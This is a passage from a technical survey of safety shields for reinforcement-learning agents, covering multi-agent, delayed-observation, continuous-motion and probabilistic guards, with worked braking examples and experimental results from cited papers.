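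A guard can direct all the robots in a team, unlike pedestrians, who are part of the environment. This makes more behaviour safe, since the guard can steer two robots past each other when each would otherwise have to avoid the other's worst moves. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applies the backward algorithm to such teams. Its central shield checks the *joint action*, which lists one action for each agent, and replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible.

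The game grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and four have 625. The number of joint positions grows in the same way. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

They therefore divided the map into blocks, each with its own shield, which covers whichever robots are currently in the block. A robot can cross a border only if both the shield it leaves and the shield it joins allow the move; otherwise it stays where it is. Because the new block's shield may block the move, the old block's shield cannot let another robot into the cell until the first one has left.

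In two tests, four simulated robots had to reach their targets without hitting each other. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unguarded learners collided about 207 times in the first layout and 14,419 times in the second. Learners with block shields had no collisions in either, but in the second layout the unguarded team earned a higher reward. On one map with two robots, the average reward was 74 with a central shield but only 38 with block shields, although the robots took almost as few steps with block shields. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that switching between shields causes delays. They also had to draw the blocks by hand.

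### Separate guards for each agent

Block shields still need observations from every robot in the block and must be able to override any of them at once. If the robots cannot communicate while they run, each needs its own guard. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show how this can rule out safe combinations of actions. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A central guard permits the other three. But if each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. The team then loses (1, 0) and (0, 1), even if one of them is the best choice.

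There are two better solutions, in which one agent chooses freely and the other always chooses 0. Merging these two pairs of guards would let both agents choose freely and so permit (1, 1). The merging argument that yields a single most permissive guard therefore fails for separate guards, and someone has to decide which agent gets more freedom.

Adalat and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. Melcer and colleagues start from one safe joint action in each state and enlarge the agents' sets of permitted actions as long as every combination remains safe. Brorholt and colleagues order the agents and let each rely on promises from those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead let all agents rely on each other's promises at once. They write each promise as a temporal-logic formula and call a set of promises, one per agent, a *contract*.

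Mutual promises could be circular, with each agent safe only because the other is assumed to be. A modified backward algorithm rules this out by checking the whole contract together. It keeps a position only if each agent can be given a non-empty set of permitted actions such that every combination of permitted actions leads to a position it also keeps. The contract passes if the starting position is kept and the promises together imply the original safety specification. The agents then don't need to communicate, but each must be able to work out its permitted set from what it observes.

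One test has a runner who must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while a helper stands on a plate. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. If the helpers may walk off at any time, the guard must keep the runner away from the doors. If both helpers promise to stay on their plates until the runner arrives, the guard can permit the crossing.

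Adalat and colleagues tested six environments. In three of them, including this one, the chosen specification could not be split into separate guards without promises. In the other three, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using such guards, and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team. The result depends on the list of candidate promises, which the program searches only up to a fixed formula length. If the list contains no workable contract, the program returns no guard, and a poor list can rule out the best safe behaviour.

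### Late and incomplete observations

The backward algorithm assumes that the guard receives the current position. But sensors and networks introduce delays, and some things cannot be observed. The general remedy is to track every position that fits the observations so far and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them.

Cano Córdoba studied delays in this way. An agent that observes the environment a few steps late still has a record of its own recent actions. With the car and the wall, the agent can calculate the current position from that record, so a delay does no harm. But a second car could have done several things in the meantime, and the guard must allow for all of them. The game must therefore also include the agent's latest actions, and its size grows exponentially with the delay. For the intersection, computing the guard took 1.5 seconds with no delay, 13 seconds with a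 half-second delay, 48 seconds with a one-second delay and 167 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

The agent also loses freedom of movement. In a grid world where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it, the robot found an average of 50 treasures in 2,000 steps with no delay. With a delay of three steps, the average fell to 30 because the guard had to keep the robot further from where it had last observed the child.

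In general, when an agent only partially observes a model with n states, there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 different sets of states the agent might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting the model into submodels that share information about the states and actions connecting them, so that their shields can be computed in parallel.

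The hardest case is a team whose members cannot communicate and see only part of the state. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), an engineer specifies which joint states may follow each other, and a program turns this into a local shield for each agent. Each shield tracks the situations that fit its own agent's observations. This can work even for blind robots. In one example, two of them start from known positions and follow a fixed sequence of safe joint states, so each shield only has to count steps.

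Yang and Yoshida tested two kinds of shield on 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles, which leaves only seven free cells. Two robots chose at random among their permitted actions:

| Shield | How far each robot sees | Collision | Shield has no safe action to offer | Both reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| Conservative | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
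| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Permissive | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

The conservative shield avoided collisions mostly by keeping the robots in place. The permissive shield did much better as long as the robots could see at least one cell ahead. With three robots that saw one cell ahead, it reduced the collision rate from 96.9% to zero, but it ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. Extending their view to two cells reduced that figure to 2.2%. A collision rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the shield ran out of safe actions.

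## Computing a guard for continuous motion

The backward algorithm marks positions one by one, so it needs a finite list of them. The car in the earlier tables had finitely many positions because its distance and speed were whole numbers. A real car can be 4.2 metres from a wall, or 4.21, with infinitely many distances in between. It also keeps moving between its controller's decisions.

Rounding each state to an entry in a table seems an obvious remedy. But a sound table has to allow for everything that can happen from every state that rounds to the same entry. This is hard to work out for a *hybrid system*, which mixes smooth motion with sudden changes, like a ball that flies and bounces. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether one set of states is reachable from another. Engineers therefore use four other methods, which give up different things:

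| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a formula for each action | Proof for every state of the model | Hard algebra beforehand, almost nothing at run time | Often the best possible |
| Cut the state space into cells and simulate | Statistical | Minutes to hours beforehand, and many more cells with each variable | Depends on the size and shape of the cells |
| Check at run time that a fallback controller still works | Proof, if the predictions cover all real behaviour | A prediction at every step | Limited by the fallback |
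| Limit how fast a safety margin may shrink | Proof, if some action always satisfies the limit | A small optimisation at every step | Depends on the margin and the limit |

### The braking-distance guard

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed v. Its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds, and the car can accelerate at rate A, coast, or brake at rate b. Under full braking it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the winning region consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2b). (A car that comes to rest exactly at the wall counts as safe here.)

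The guard may permit acceleration if the car will still be in this region when the controller next has a chance to brake. In T seconds of acceleration, the car travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT. The condition is therefore

d − (vT + AT²/2) ≥ (v + AT)²/(2b).

The right-hand side equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(AT²/2 + vT). Adding the distance travelled to both sides gives the guard

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

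The first term is the current stopping distance. The second is the distance covered during a period of acceleration plus the increase in stopping distance from the higher speed. For v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the guard requires 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.35 metres to accelerate. Coasting (A = 0) requires 50 metres, and braking requires 40. If the controller made a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car could accelerate with as little as 42.8 metres left, so a faster controller makes the guard more permissive with the same brakes.

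The guard only needs to check the margin d − v²/(2b) at the end of the period, because the margin only shrinks while the car accelerates or coasts. Full braking keeps the margin constant, so the guard can permit it everywhere in the winning region. The usual induction then shows that the car never hits the wall, including between decisions.

### Filling in the conditions automatically

This derivation takes a few lines for one car and one wall, but harder problems need more insight. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, automate it. Their program produces a *control envelope*, which is a guard in the form of one formula per action. The engineer supplies the actions, the differential equations of the motion, the control period and the safety condition, and leaves blanks for the winning region and the condition on each action. The program treats the controller and its environment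 as two players and fills in the blanks as follows:

1. It looks for the states from which the controller can stay safe for endlessly many periods. The endless loop would keep a direct calculation from finishing, so the program first lets the controller use only one action forever, such as braking. This removes the loop.
2. It uses the resulting formula as the winning region. For a train that must stop before the end of its cleared track, the formula says that the remaining distance must exceed v²/(2b).
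3. For each action, it calculates when one period of that action is sure to end inside the region. For the train, this gives the condition on acceleration derived above, and no condition on braking.
4. It simplifies the results to plain arithmetic that a controller can evaluate quickly.

Restricting the controller in step 1 can make the region too small, but it cannot make the guard unsafe, because a controller with more options can still do what the restricted one does. Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can only move left or down through a corridor with a bend. In the vertical part, moving down forever is safe. In the horizontal part, the robot has to go left and then down at the bend, so no single action is safe forever. The program therefore also considers plans with a limited number of switches between actions.

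With one switch, it adds the horizontal part if the robot travels less than the corridor's width in one control period. A faster robot could pass the bend between two decisions and enter the dead end behind it, where both actions lead into a wall. A second switch adds nothing further.

The train's region is also as large as possible. Braking always leaves at least as much margin as accelerating, so if braking can't keep the train safe, no other action can.

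The program solved eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and a theorem prover confirmed every solution. For six of the problems, Kabra and colleagues checked by hand that the guard was the most permissive possible. The other two involve differential equations that the program cannot solve exactly, so it approximated.

Unlike a table, a formula also covers every value of A, b and T at once, and corridors of infinite length. The main obstacle is the algebra, because the computation it requires can grow doubly exponentially with the complexity of the formulas. One problem took 26 seconds when the program simplified its intermediate results, but would have exceeded a 20-minute limit otherwise.

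### Envelopes for other objectives

CESAR needs problems of a fixed form, in which the controller picks from a short list of actions and the environment then moves. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction. The players can move in any order, repeat steps and choose any real number, and the objective can include reaching a goal. The method gives each stage of the game a formula that describes states from which the controller can still win. The guard permits a choice if that choice leads to a state that satisfies the next stage's formula.

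In their introductory example, a position x must stay positive. In each round, the controller can either add a number a to the velocity v any number of times, or lower v by 1 and choose a new a. The environment then lets x change at rate v for any length of time, so the controller must finish its turn with v ≥ 0. The second option therefore requires v ≥ 1. The first is available if v ≥ 0 or a > 0, because adding a positive number enough times will make any velocity non-negative.

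The guard requires only that a finite way out remains, and it leaves the controller to take it eventually. Because the guard sets no limit on the number of additions, it avoids the arbitrary deadlines that make guards for "eventually" objectives too strict. Kabra and colleagues prove that every game in their logic has a most permissive solution of this kind. They also identify a class of solutions for which a program can check quickly whether a controller's choice is permitted.

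### Updating the guard while the system runs

The braking-distance guard takes b as given. A designer who does not know exactly how strong the brakes are has to build the guard for the weakest possible brakes, even if the real ones are much better. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the guard become more permissive as measurements come in.

In one of their examples, a train commanded to accelerate at rate u actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The guard uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Suppose the strongest braking command is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.8, and φ is at most 0.5. The train can then count on braking at 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 m/s², and needs 57 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate rises to 4.65 m/s² and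 the stopping distance falls to 43 metres.

An engineer proves the guard safe once, for all possible values of the bounds, so the train needs no new proof while it runs. The proof has to show that tighter bounds never shrink the winning region. Otherwise, learning more about the brakes could leave the train outside the region.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability ε of being wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of zσ, where z is about 5.2 for ε = 10⁻⁷. Averaging n independent measurements of the same quantity reduces the margin to zσ/√n. Each new bound uses up part of a *safety budget*, such as 10⁻⁶ for the whole run. Once the budget is used up, the guard keeps using the existing bounds without updating them. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation during the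 run is at most the initial budget if the model and the noise assumptions are correct.

The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. It must make these choices without seeing the measured values and cannot use the same measurement in two control periods. Otherwise, it might keep only the measurements that happened to make the brakes look good, and the stated probabilities would no longer be correct.

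In a second example, the track's slope is unknown and varies from place to place. If the slope can change only gradually, a measurement at one point also narrows the range of possible slopes nearby. The guard relies less on that measurement as the train moves away from where it was taken.

### A grid over the state space

If the algebra is too hard, a program can divide the state space into cells and run the backward algorithm on the cells. An action leads from one cell to another if it can take some state in the first to some state in the second. The guard permits the same actions in every state of a cell. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a guard is safe for the original system if the list of transitions between cells is complete.

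A grid makes the guard less permissive. Suppose each cell covers 1 metre of distance and 1 metre per second of speed. The car that is 54.35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s then shares a cell with cars that are 54 metres away at almost 21 m/s. Those cars would need about 59 metres to accelerate safely, so the guard has to forbid acceleration in the whole cell. These errors build up as the algorithm works backwards, and with a coarse grid it may mark every cell as unsafe. Halving the cell width reduces the errors, but it multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ when there are k variables.

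Finding all the transitions is the most difficult part. Brorholt and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. Each bounce takes away a random 3% to 15% of its speed, and the ball must never come to rest. The first way uses the program JuliaReach to calculate a set that is certain to contain every reachable state. The second simulates the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where it goes. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, the results were:

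| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Guard safe by construction |
| Simulation, 4 points per cell | 17 min | No failure in a million test runs |
| Simulation, 16 points per cell | 19 min | No failure in a million test runs |

The faster method does not prove that the guard is safe, because simulation can miss a transition and the guard may then permit an unsafe action. This happened on a coarser grid of 900,000 cells, where the ball came to rest in a test of a guard computed with 4 points per cell. With 16 or more points per cell, there were no failures.

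In these tests, an agent chose at random among the permitted actions, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and so rarely need the guard. A million runs without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that such an agent fails in at most about 5 runs per million. They are weaker evidence about a trained agent, which could visit a faulty cell far more often if it could gain reward there.

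Another test, on a circuit that converts 10 volts to 15, shows that too few samples can mislead. On the coarsest grid, simulating from two points per dimension produced a guard that passed all the test runs. With three or four points per dimension, the method found additional transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe. The first guard existed only because the sparser sampling had missed those transitions. On the finer grids, every sampling density produced a guard. Recomputing a guard with more samples is a useful check before relying on it.

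### Choosing better coordinates

Grids work poorly if the system moves at an angle to the cell boundaries. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) gives the example of an object that circles an obstacle. On a coarse square grid, every cell contains some state from which the object moves into a marked cell, so the algorithm eventually marks them all. If the grid instead uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the object stays at the same distance, so the marking does not spread.

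For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. They tried two other systems as well:

| System | New coordinates | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle and radius | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and offset from a fitted curve | 900 → 400 | 0.5 s → 0.2 s |

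The 19 minutes for the ball come from the 2023 experiment with 3.6 million cells, so the table overstates the time saved, though the reduction is still very large.

A guard that is safe in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones, but finding good coordinates takes insight. If the grid for the ball uses energy and height instead of energy and velocity, the algorithm marks every cell, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful quantity that stays constant, so they ran the backward algorithm for three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundaries, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve.

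*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the sampling method in a tool. The user provides a model, a safety condition and a grid. For the bouncing ball, the tool computed a guard with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds. A table this large is a burden for a small onboard computer, so a second program merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions. This reduced the table to 2,972 regions without changing what the guard permits.

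The tool found no failures in 10,000 runs, which rules out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 1,900 with 99% confidence. The tool samples random effects such as the loss of speed, whereas the 2023 method covered them systematically, so the tool is more likely to miss a rare outcome. The user can reduce this risk by repeating each simulation. The user also has to decide which variables to leave out of the grid and whether leaving the grid counts as safe. A mistake in either decision can make the guard unsound.

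### Reachable sets with a fallback controller

Instead of computing the whole guard in advance, a system can check each proposed action as it runs. It permits the action only if it can verify that a fallback controller will still keep it safe afterwards. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach during the proposed action, given the limits on disturbances and measurement errors.
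2. Continue the calculation with the fallback controller in charge, until the system is in a set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still.
3. If none of these states violates the specification, permit the action and store the new fallback plan.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback plan from the previous check.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s coasts for half a second, then brakes at between 4 and 5 m/s². In the worst case, it covers 5 metres while coasting and 12.5 metres while braking, and stops after 3 seconds. A pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s can cover 6 metres in that time. Coasting is therefore safe if no pedestrian is within 6 metres of the area the car would sweep over.

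A more precise check compares the car's position with the pedestrian's possible positions at each moment. After one second, for example, the car is about 9.4 metres along its path and the pedestrian has moved at most 2 metres. This check takes more computation, but it permits more actions.

As with finite models, the guarantee requires a model that covers all real behaviour, which Krasowski and colleagues call a *conformant* model.

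The method forbids some safe actions because the sets are larger than they need to be and the fallback may not be the best response. For example, a car whose only fallback is braking has to reject an action if only swerving would keep it safe afterward. But the system needs to check only one action at a time. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fallback the only practical replacement for a forbidden action when calculating the whole permitted set would take too long.

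A designer can also compute all or part of the winning region in advance, so that the run-time check only has to look one step ahead. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the whole region by solving a continuous version of the safety game, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, therefore rule it out for traffic with many vehicles. They also point out that a fallback can cause abrupt changes, because an action that only just fails the check may lead to full braking.

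### Barrier functions

A barrier function h(x) measures how far a state x is from danger. It is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. The guard permits an action if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly once it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. If the inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

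For many machines, the state changes according to dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, where u is the control input. The inequality then becomes

∇h(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The state is known when the input is chosen, so this is a linear inequality in u. Projecting onto the permitted inputs is therefore fast, both during training and afterwards.

In the simplest case, a robot directly controls the speed u at which it approaches a wall. If h is the distance d to the wall, then dh/dt = −u and the inequality becomes u ≤ αd. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away, but only 1 m/s from 2 metres away. If the agent proposes 6 m/s at 10 metres, the shield reduces this to 5 m/s.

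A car controls its acceleration a rather than its speed, so h has to account for braking. The margin from the braking-distance guard, h = d − v²/(2b), does so. It changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), which gives the condition

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At h = 0 this requires full braking, which is always available. The car that is 54.35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with b = 5, has a margin of h = 14.35 metres. With α = 1, it has to brake at 1.41 m/s² or more, although it may accelerate at 2 m/s² under the formula proved earlier. With α = 2, it may accelerate at up to 2.175 m/s².

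This last value is too high for a controller that decides only every half second. After half a second at that acceleration, the car would need 0.39 metres more than it has left to stop. The inequality guarantees safety only if it holds at every instant, so a controller that acts at intervals needs an additional margin or a condition designed for discrete steps.

A designer who understood the motion wrote both functions in these examples. One can also learn h from data, but the learned function then needs separate verification.

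### Keeping the inequality satisfiable

A function that seems a reasonable safety margin may fail if no available action satisfies the inequality. Xu and colleagues note that there is no general method for finding a valid barrier function when acceleration and steering have limits. Engineers therefore often use a plausible candidate, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, without a guarantee that it will work.

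A common condition for discrete time steps is

hₖ₊₂ ≥ (1 − λ)hₖ₊₁,

where hₖ is the margin at step k and λ is the largest fraction by which it may shrink per step. The condition looks two steps ahead because, in the model that Xu and colleagues use, the current acceleration does not affect the vehicle's position until then.

Suppose h is the distance to a stationary vehicle, λ is 0.1 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 metres per step, which the condition allows as long as the margin before the step is at least 20 metres. But the car needs 40 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². Once the margin has fallen to 18 metres, the car can satisfy the condition only by slowing to 18 m/s or less for the next step, and full braking can only reduce its speed to 19.5 m/s. The permitted set is then empty and a collision is unavoidable, even though the condition permitted every action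 that led to this state.

The solution of Xu and colleagues is to predict what would happen if all vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes. They define B as the smallest margin that would occur during this manoeuvre, and require

Bₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − λ)Bₖ.

Full braking always satisfies this condition because the prediction already assumes it, so braking cannot reduce the smallest predicted margin. So if the vehicles start in a state from which they can all stop safely, the permitted set never becomes empty. In the example, B is roughly the distance minus the 40 metres needed to stop. The car has to start slowing down at about 60 metres, where B is about 20 metres and coasting for one step would use up a tenth of it.

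With λ = 1, the condition requires only that the vehicles can still stop safely after the next step. This is the same check as in the fallback method, but the car takes the nearest permitted action instead of switching to full braking. Smaller values of λ make the car slow down earlier and more gradually.

Two cars could each choose an action that is safe if the other brakes but unsafe if both carry out their chosen actions. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the permitted loss of margin between the two cars, giving more of it to the car that is approaching the other. Each car can then compute its own action from one broadcast of positions, speeds and routes per step. The method also treats cars as rectangles, whereas many earlier methods used circles, which take up too much room in a narrow lane.

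In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the method prevented every collision that the unsafe learned policies would have caused, and its guarantee held at every step. Each of the other methods tested had collisions, lost its guarantee, or used full braking much more often. Xu and colleagues also used recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles. Their policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

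The proof applies to a simplified model of the vehicles and only to the moments when the controllers act. It also assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate and exchange data without delays or losses. A real roundabout with human drivers and unreliable radio links would not meet these conditions.

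## Guards that accept a small risk of collision

If a model allows the brakes to fail at any step, a guard that requires absolute safety keeps the car parked, however unlikely brake failure is. Sensor failures present the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that a model without sensor failures is too optimistic, while one that assumes the sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

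A probabilistic objective sets a limit instead: from the starting state, the probability of ever reaching a bad state must be at most a chosen threshold. To work with this objective, a program first calculates the lowest achievable risk V(s) for every state s. V is 1 in bad states, and everywhere else

V(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Suppose that the brakes of the car driving towards a wall fail with probability 0.001 each time it uses them, and that the car then keeps its speed for that step. This gives:

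| Speed and free cells | If the brakes work | If they fail | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1, 0 cells | parked | crash | 1 in 1,000 |
| Speed 1, 1 cell | parked | speed 1, 0 cells | 1 in a million |
| Speed 2, 1 cell | speed 1, 0 cells | crash | 2 in 1,000 |
| Speed 2, 2 cells | speed 1, 1 cell | speed 2, 0 cells (crash follows) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Speed 2, 3 cells | speed 1, 2 cells | speed 2, 1 cell | 2 in a million |

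At speed 2, the car needs three free cells with these imperfect brakes and a collision risk limit of 1 in 10,000, up from one with perfect brakes. The two extra cells are a small restriction compared with allowing no risk, which would keep the car from moving at all.

### The local rule

The same calculation gives a risk for each action, Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). This is the probability of harm if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The obvious guard compares this risk with a threshold in each state.

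Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare it with the safest available action. Their shield permits a in s if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield permits everything. The permitted set is never empty, because the safest action always passes. But if some action has no risk at all, any δ above 0 rules out every action that has some.

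Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed limit ε instead and permit action a in state s if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, usually counting only harm within a finite number of steps. Some states can then have no permitted actions, so the guard needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. In one demonstration, limits of 0.03 and 0.05 let a drone fly between two buildings in a side wind, while a limit of zero made it fly around them.

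Jansen and colleagues tested their rule on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², still far too many to process at once. The program therefore examined each decision separately and looked only ten steps ahead. For the largest maze, this took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

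During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, it rose from 4% to 40%, and with three ghosts, from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the player never won with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded.

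### Why small risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues use a chain of five states, S0 to S4, to show what a local rule does not determine. In each of the first four states, the agent can take action A, which moves it safely to the next state, or action B, which causes a failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves it to the next state. The probability of failure within four steps must be at most 0.1.

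An agent that takes B once and A three times meets this limit exactly, so Q for B is 0.1 in every state, and a local rule with ε = 0.1 permits it. An agent that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, although the rule permits every step. Out of 1,000 runs, about 100 fail at the first step, 90 at the second, 81 at the third and 73 at the fourth. This happens because Q covers only future failures and is calculated at each step as if the agent will take A from then on, even if it has taken B at every step so far.

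Should the shield permit B in S1? Könighofer and colleagues describe three possible answers:

1. Yes, because the agent can still stay within the limit from there.
2. Only if the agent did not take B in S0.
3. No.

They choose the first, and acknowledge that a shielded agent can then break the specification. The second keeps the total within the limit, but it is harder to compute and restricts an agent because of a risk it has already survived. The third works in this chain, but in other models it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

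Jansen and colleagues also warn that their rule can permit a sequence of bad choices that leads to a violation with high probability. They consider a stricter rule that judges each action by its risk if the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. In the chain, this rule would forbid even A in S0, because taking B three times afterwards leads to failure with probability 0.271. No action would be permitted at the start, although an agent that always takes A never fails.

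### A left turn across traffic

An early driving application shows that a local rule can perform well in practice without giving the guarantee its threshold suggests. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. Another car could come from either side, a pedestrian could use any of three crosswalks, and both varied their speed at random. The learning car could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

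The specification was ¬collision U goal, with a required probability of 0.9999. The program divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 metres per second. For each action, it calculated the highest probability of reaching the goal without a collision, and permitted the action if that probability exceeded 0.9999. It interpolated between grid points. If no action qualified, the car took the safest one.

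As Cano Córdoba later did in the parking lot, Bouton and colleagues combined separate guards, one for the other car and one for the pedestrian. If the two guards had no action in common, the car braked hard, which is always safe in this scenario. They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy:

| Policy | Collisions, pedestrian only | Steps | Collisions, car only | Steps | Collisions, both | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
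| Random among permitted actions | 0% | 77 | 0% | 76 | 0% | 87 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% | 42 | 2.18% | 27 | 3.62% | 42 |
| Learned with a collision penalty | 0.63% | 23 | 0.20% | 15 | 0.96% | 22 |
| Learned under the guard | 0% | 17 | 0% | 22 | 0% | 28 |

The guarded learner was faster than the unguarded one when it had only a pedestrian to avoid, and slower in the other two cases. Adjusting the penalty did not make the unguarded learner as safe as the guarded one. With a penalty of 5 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the unguarded car stayed where it was.

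The chain shows that 0.9999 is not guaranteed for the trained policy, although Bouton and colleagues describe it as a guarantee. If each of 20 steps used up the full allowance of 0.0001, the total risk could approach 0.002. The simulations suggest that the risk was much lower, since even random choices among permitted actions caused no collisions. But 10,000 runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is not enough to confirm a limit of 1 in 10,000. The simulated road users also behaved as the model assumed, so the test is weak evidence about real traffic.

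### No shield can do both jobs

For absolute safety, the most permissive guard limits the total risk and still leaves every safe agent alone. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no guard can do both.

The definition of a shield is very broad. A shield receives the agent's proposed choice, which may be random, such as "brake with probability 0.7", and the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent made its earlier choices. It returns either the proposed choice or a different one. The only information it lacks is the agent's plans for situations that have not occurred in this run.

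A small example is enough for the proof. Suppose a car ends up on the left or right road with equal probability. On either road, it can drive cautiously and never crash, or drive recklessly and certainly crash. The probability of a crash must be at most 0.5.

| On the left road | On the right road | Probability of a crash | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | 0 | yes |
| reckless | cautious | 0.5 | yes |
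| cautious | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Now the car is on the left road and proposes to drive recklessly. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which is safe. If the shield permits this, it has to block reckless driving on the right road to rule out the policy in the last row, but that interferes with the policy in the third row, which is also safe.

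For other thresholds, a random first step produces the same dilemma. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, the first step could cause a crash with probability 0.05, lead to the two roads with probability 0.1, and otherwise end the trip safely. The total probability of a crash then stays within 0.1 only if the probability of a crash on the roads is at most 0.5.

The difficulty is that the limit applies to all possible runs together, while the shield observes only one of them. This does not matter when the threshold is 0, because a single run that can end in a crash makes a policy unsafe. The theorem also explains why merging guards no longer works. For example, a shield that permits reckless driving only on the left and one that permits it only on the right are both safe, but combining them produces an unsafe shield.

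### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield has no information about what the agent would do in other runs, so it must rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues analyse the two extreme assumptions.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent takes the safest actions everywhere outside the observed run. It keeps a tally of the extra risk that the agent has taken. Each choice adds

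(probability of getting this far) × (Q of the choice − V of the state).

For a random choice, Q is the average over the actions. The shield permits a choice as long as the tally stays at or below the threshold minus V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. After that, it permits only the safest actions.

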